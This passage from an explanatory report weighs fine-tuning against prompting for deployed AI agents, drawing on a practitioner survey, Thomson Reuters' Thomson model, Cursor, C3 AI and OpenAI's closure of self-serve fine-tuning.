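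An earlier experiment, Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, supports this. A frontier model rewrote the customer-service policies as short, explicit steps, which raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 22%. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, built a router that automatically chooses a model for each tool-calling request, because they found that developers default to large models and overspend.

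The method works only if the team can tell successful runs from failed ones, and Nambiar's 7% leaves out developer time. If adapting the prompts took $10,000 of developer time and cut the shop's cost per request from $0.0021 to 7% of that, then by the break-even formula the shop would recover the money after about 5 million requests.

After that reduction, each request would cost only $0.00015. Even if fine-tuning then made the agent free to run, recovering $20,000 would take about 136 million requests.

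## Surveys and reports from deployed systems

Most teams that run agents for real users and have described their methods leave the model's weights unchanged. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the developers of 20 agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. They collected the answers between April and November 2025, when the teams' best models included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, both now old.

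The 20 interviewed teams had trained their models as follows:

| Approach | Agents |
|---|---|
| Ready-made models with no further training | 14 |
| SFT as a regular practice | 2 |
| SFT only for some business clients | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 |

Four of the five teams that used supervised fine-tuning ran their fine-tuned models alongside models they had not fine-tuned. Two teams fine-tuned regularly, to teach the model their business's own subject matter. The other three did so only when a client had suitable data and the gain seemed worth the cost.

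The study's headline figure, that 70% of teams rely on prompting, comes from these 20 interviews, not the larger survey. Pan and colleagues started with their own professional contacts, and most of the teams were in the Americas. Even with a random sample of 20, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

### Why most teams leave the weights alone

Two teams said existing models already did the job. Others said that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take a lot of work, and that a new model version means paying for the training again. Saving money was seldom a strong motive, because running the agent cost very little compared with the nurses and engineers whose time it saved. One exception was a team that had so many requests that a hosted model would have cost too much. It fine-tuned an open model for infrastructure maintenance on processors the company already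 owned.

The survey also suggests that these teams would save little by training their system prompts into the weights, because many of the prompts are already short. Of the 33 deployed agents whose developers gave a prompt length, 52% had a system prompt of under 500 tokens, and only 12% had one of more than 10,000.

Prompts can break after a model upgrade too. Some teams keep an old model running beside the new one because their prompts and tests depend on how the old one behaves. Rewriting a prompt is still quicker than setting up a new training run, which may be why the teams worry more about upgrades when considering training.

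Few of these teams could test whether training would have worked better. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with expected answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and side-by-side trials of two versions. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a developer guide, tells teams to set up such tests before they invest in training. The teams also hadn't tried everything they could to improve their prompts. Only one of the 20 had tried to optimise its prompts automatically, and in the survey 9% of deployed agents used a prompt optimiser. The 14 untrained agents are therefore good evidence of what teams find practical, but they provide little evidence about which method produces the better agent.

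Reliability was still the teams' biggest problem. They dealt with it mainly by restricting what the agent could do:

- In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.
- Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams gave the agent a fixed workflow and let it complete the tasks within it.
- Some agents could read the company's systems but not change them, or could make changes only in a test environment.

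The kitchenware shop could do the same. Its program could call `check_policy` automatically at the start of every refund case, so the check would no longer depend on the model, and staff could approve refunds above a certain sum. In short episodes, one mistake is also less likely to lead to another. None of these measures requires training, and the rule of thumb about behaviour and facts doesn't cover them.

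### Agents that must answer quickly

Most of the agents in the survey had plenty of time. About two thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, since even a slow agent was much faster than a person doing the same work. Among the 20 interviewed teams, the few with a strict time limit were much more likely to train a model:

| | Trained weights | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit on response time | 3 | 1 |
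| No strict limit | 3 | 13 |

If time limits did not affect the choice, at least three of the six trained agents would fall in the top row by chance about 6% of the time. Pan and colleagues rightly call the pattern an observation and make no claim about how common it is.

The link makes sense, though, because small models respond faster than large ones but make more mistakes. Fine-tuning can recover some of the lost accuracy, as it did for Airbnb's pricing classifier. The fourth team with a strict time limit, which runs a voice agent, didn't fine-tune its model and saved time with techniques such as caching. A team with a slow agent could try such techniques before fine-tuning.

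### Thomson Reuters

Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax software, began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning before trying a heavier form of training. The LoRA fine-tuning improved the tasks it targeted but made the models worse at others.

In *How we built Thomson*, Kardos-Nyheim (2026) describes this kind of damage from inside the company and cites a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan to argue that a model's ability to follow instructions erodes before its knowledge does. That would be a serious problem for an agent, because most of its rules are given as instructions. A refund agent could learn the shop's tone of voice but become more likely to ignore the instruction to wait for confirmation.

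The company then built its own model, Thomson, which it announced in August 2026. The model is based on Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model several times larger than those in most of the controlled training experiments. The company's technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), describes training that adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. The company first trained the model on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text. Later stages trained it to do research with the company's own search tools and used reinforcement learning to reward accurate citations.

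The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing. The whole project cost about $40 million over two years, roughly 90 times as much, including staff, legal experts, failed experiments and infrastructure. Much of that work is reusable, so a second model should cost far less. But a break-even calculation that counts only the training run would greatly underestimate the cost of a project like this one.

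An intermediate model called Snowdon, developed with Imperial College London, shows what one stage of training did. Snowdon is Qwen3.5-397B after training to change its values, chiefly to make it more politically neutral, and according to Kardos-Nyheim it served as the base for Thomson. These are the company's own scores (%), all from the same testing software:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
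|---|---|---|---|
| Legal agent tasks (a benchmark from Harvey) | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| General agent tasks | 85.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial safety tests | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

The first stage greatly improved political neutrality, but scores for legal agent tasks, robustness and safety fell by 14 to 25 points. The later stages raised the legal score above its starting level and recovered most of the loss in safety. Coding got worse at both stages. A smaller version of Thomson, based on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, also ended up slightly worse at coding than the model it started from (37.4% against 39.8%). Its legal score did not fall in the first stage, so the larger model's drop may be specific to one training run.

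Unlike most company reports, this one compares the model before and after training. But it has no results for Qwen3.5-397B with a carefully optimised prompt, so it can't show how much of the 15-point gain on legal agent tasks required spending $40 million.

Another of the company's comparisons changes both the model and the sources it searches. Kardos-Nyheim reports that 83% of the claims in Thomson's research reports were supported by their cited sources, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading models. But Thomson searched the company's legal databases, Westlaw and Practical Law, while the other two searched the open web. A model without Thomson's training might have done nearly as well with access to Westlaw.

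The largest improvement that Thomson Reuters reports in CoCounsel, its legal assistant, came from a new agent architecture and better tools, not from training or a new model. CoCounsel used to answer about 25% of an internal set of legal questions correctly on the first attempt, and a rebuilt version answers more than 70%. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, gives this explanation in an interview by Bronsdon (2026), *Thomson 1*, and treats the later training of Thomson as separate.

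Hron told Lorica that Thomson handles only about 5% to 10% of the model computation in CoCounsel. Its first use is in Tabular Analysis, a feature that reviews large sets of documents, such as the contracts in a company takeover. SiliconANGLE reports that administrators can choose a different model for the feature. For other work, CoCounsel uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as some smaller ones. Hron expects Thomson's share to grow, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson* (2026).

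A model trained at great expense to use research tools is used mostly for document review, which is closer to the work of Airbnb's classifier than to that of the refund agent. Document review suits a company-owned model because the volume is high and the task changes little from one document to the next.

The project also ran into inconsistent examples. Kardos-Nyheim cites a study in which three legal experts marked the same answers on a ten-point scale and differed by nearly two points on average. In response, Thomson Reuters measured how well its experts agreed and wrote detailed marking guides. When agreement dropped, it first suspected that the instructions were at fault, rather than the expert. The shop could check agreement with little effort by giving two staff members the same 50 refund cases before it trains on either one's decisions.

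### Cursor, C3 AI and others

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains a model called Composer. Lorica writes that the company chose the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 as Composer's base after testing several candidates on coding knowledge and on Cursor's own code. It then trained the model in coding environments with tools that resemble those in the product.

This avoids the mismatch between training examples and real use that OpenAI warns about. It also ties the model more closely to one set of tools, and the renaming experiments suggest that such a model could perform worse when the tools change. Cursor is well placed to handle this because it controls both the tools and the training, while a shop that depends on a payment provider's interface controls only the training.

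Programmers at C3 AI, a business software company, use an in-house system for defining data types that hardly appears in public training data. According to the company's own figures, reported by Lorica, models with retrieval alone passed 11% of its internal coding tests. Leading models that also had agents and tools passed about 60%, but took about two minutes to respond.

The rise from 11% to 60% needed no training, so much of the problem lay in how the models looked up and used the information. Retrieval did much better in controlled comparisons, so the 11% is not representative of retrieval in general. C3 AI later trained its own model, Narwhal, partly to fix slow responses, which fits the pattern Pan and colleagues noticed. Narwhal now handles coding, documentation and customer support specific to C3 AI's products.

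Other companies have trained models for narrower jobs. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, replaced a GPT model with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for summarisation, which is not an agent task. Reddit trained a model to moderate posts and says it replaced several older models and misses fewer threats than before. Neither result provides much evidence about choosing tools or keeping to a format over a long conversation.

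These companies also chose to publish their accounts, and several of them sell AI products. The light LoRA training at Thomson Reuters is a rare published failure, and it appeared only in an account of a later success.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI began to offer fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024, and its 2025 guide for businesses compared a fine-tuned model to a tailored suit. Less than two years after the GPT-4o launch, it started to close the service in three steps:

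| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never used the service |
| July 2, 2026 | Those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | Everyone else |

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats", that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer customers need fine-tuning as a result.

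This is relevant to the rule of thumb because following formats and instructions is behaviour, and OpenAI's guide to SFT lists both among its suitable uses. If a new model follows a format reliably when asked, a team no longer has to train for it. The results with constrained decoding and better prompts also suggest that this training may be unnecessary.

The falling demand has another possible explanation. The guide offers SFT only for the GPT-4.1 family, whose models date from April 2025. Customers therefore had to choose between an old model they could train and a much better one they could only prompt. Many would have picked the new model even if fine-tuning would have improved it further. Settling the question would require comparing a current model before and after fine-tuning, and OpenAI's statement doesn't include such a comparison. The email also doesn't cover needless tool calls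 or variation between runs.

Laurie Voss of Arize, whom Sawers also quotes, says that a few companies with specialist staff, such as Cursor, train models more than ever, while most teams now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged. Forrester's *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen*, by contrast, argues that the moment for fine-tuned models has arrived, mostly through further training of open-weight models. The two views differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI's withdrawal doesn't affect open-weight models.

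A team that wants to train a model still has several options:

- **Open-weight models.** The team can use LoRA or any other method, on its own processors or rented ones.
- **Google and Anthropic models.** In May 2026, Sawers reported that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock.
- **Amazon Nova Forge.** This service provides partly trained models and the computing to continue their training. Reddit used it for its moderation model.

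Providers can change the terms for hosted models quickly, as OpenAI has done, so a team should check which model versions a provider will fine-tune and how long it promises to run them.

### When the base model retires

A model tuned on OpenAI's service lasts only as long as its base model. The trainable version of GPT-4.1 nano dates from April 14, 2025, and OpenAI scheduled its tuned versions to shut down about 18 months later. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the last two models on the SFT list. A customer who trains one just before the January 6 deadline could therefore use it for little more than a week.

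OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It suggests replacing a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5.4 nano, which is not on its list of models that customers can fine-tune. A team that relies on the fine-tuned model therefore has to recreate the trained behaviour with a prompt or move to another provider. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one developer asked whether the money spent on training GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

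When a base model is retired, the team still owns its training examples and can use them as test cases for the new model, as worked examples in the new model's prompt, or as training data for an open-weight model. The team should therefore keep the examples in a plain format that doesn't depend on one provider's template. When it works out whether training will pay for itself, it should count only the months until the base model's likely retirement.

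Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a team has downloaded, but it still falls behind newer models. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training was equivalent to up to seven months of progress by the largest AI companies. The company made this comparison itself. It covers a broad range of tasks, so the lead on specialised legal work may last longer. Still, the estimate suggests that a team that trains once and stops could soon find that a newer model does the job as well without fine-tuning.

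Companies that continue to train their own models plan for changes of base model. Thomson Reuters has changed Thomson's base model many times, and C3 AI has repeated its training on five generations of base models. Each change requires new training runs and a full round of tests, so the companies keep the data, the tests and the staff who maintain them from one model to the next.
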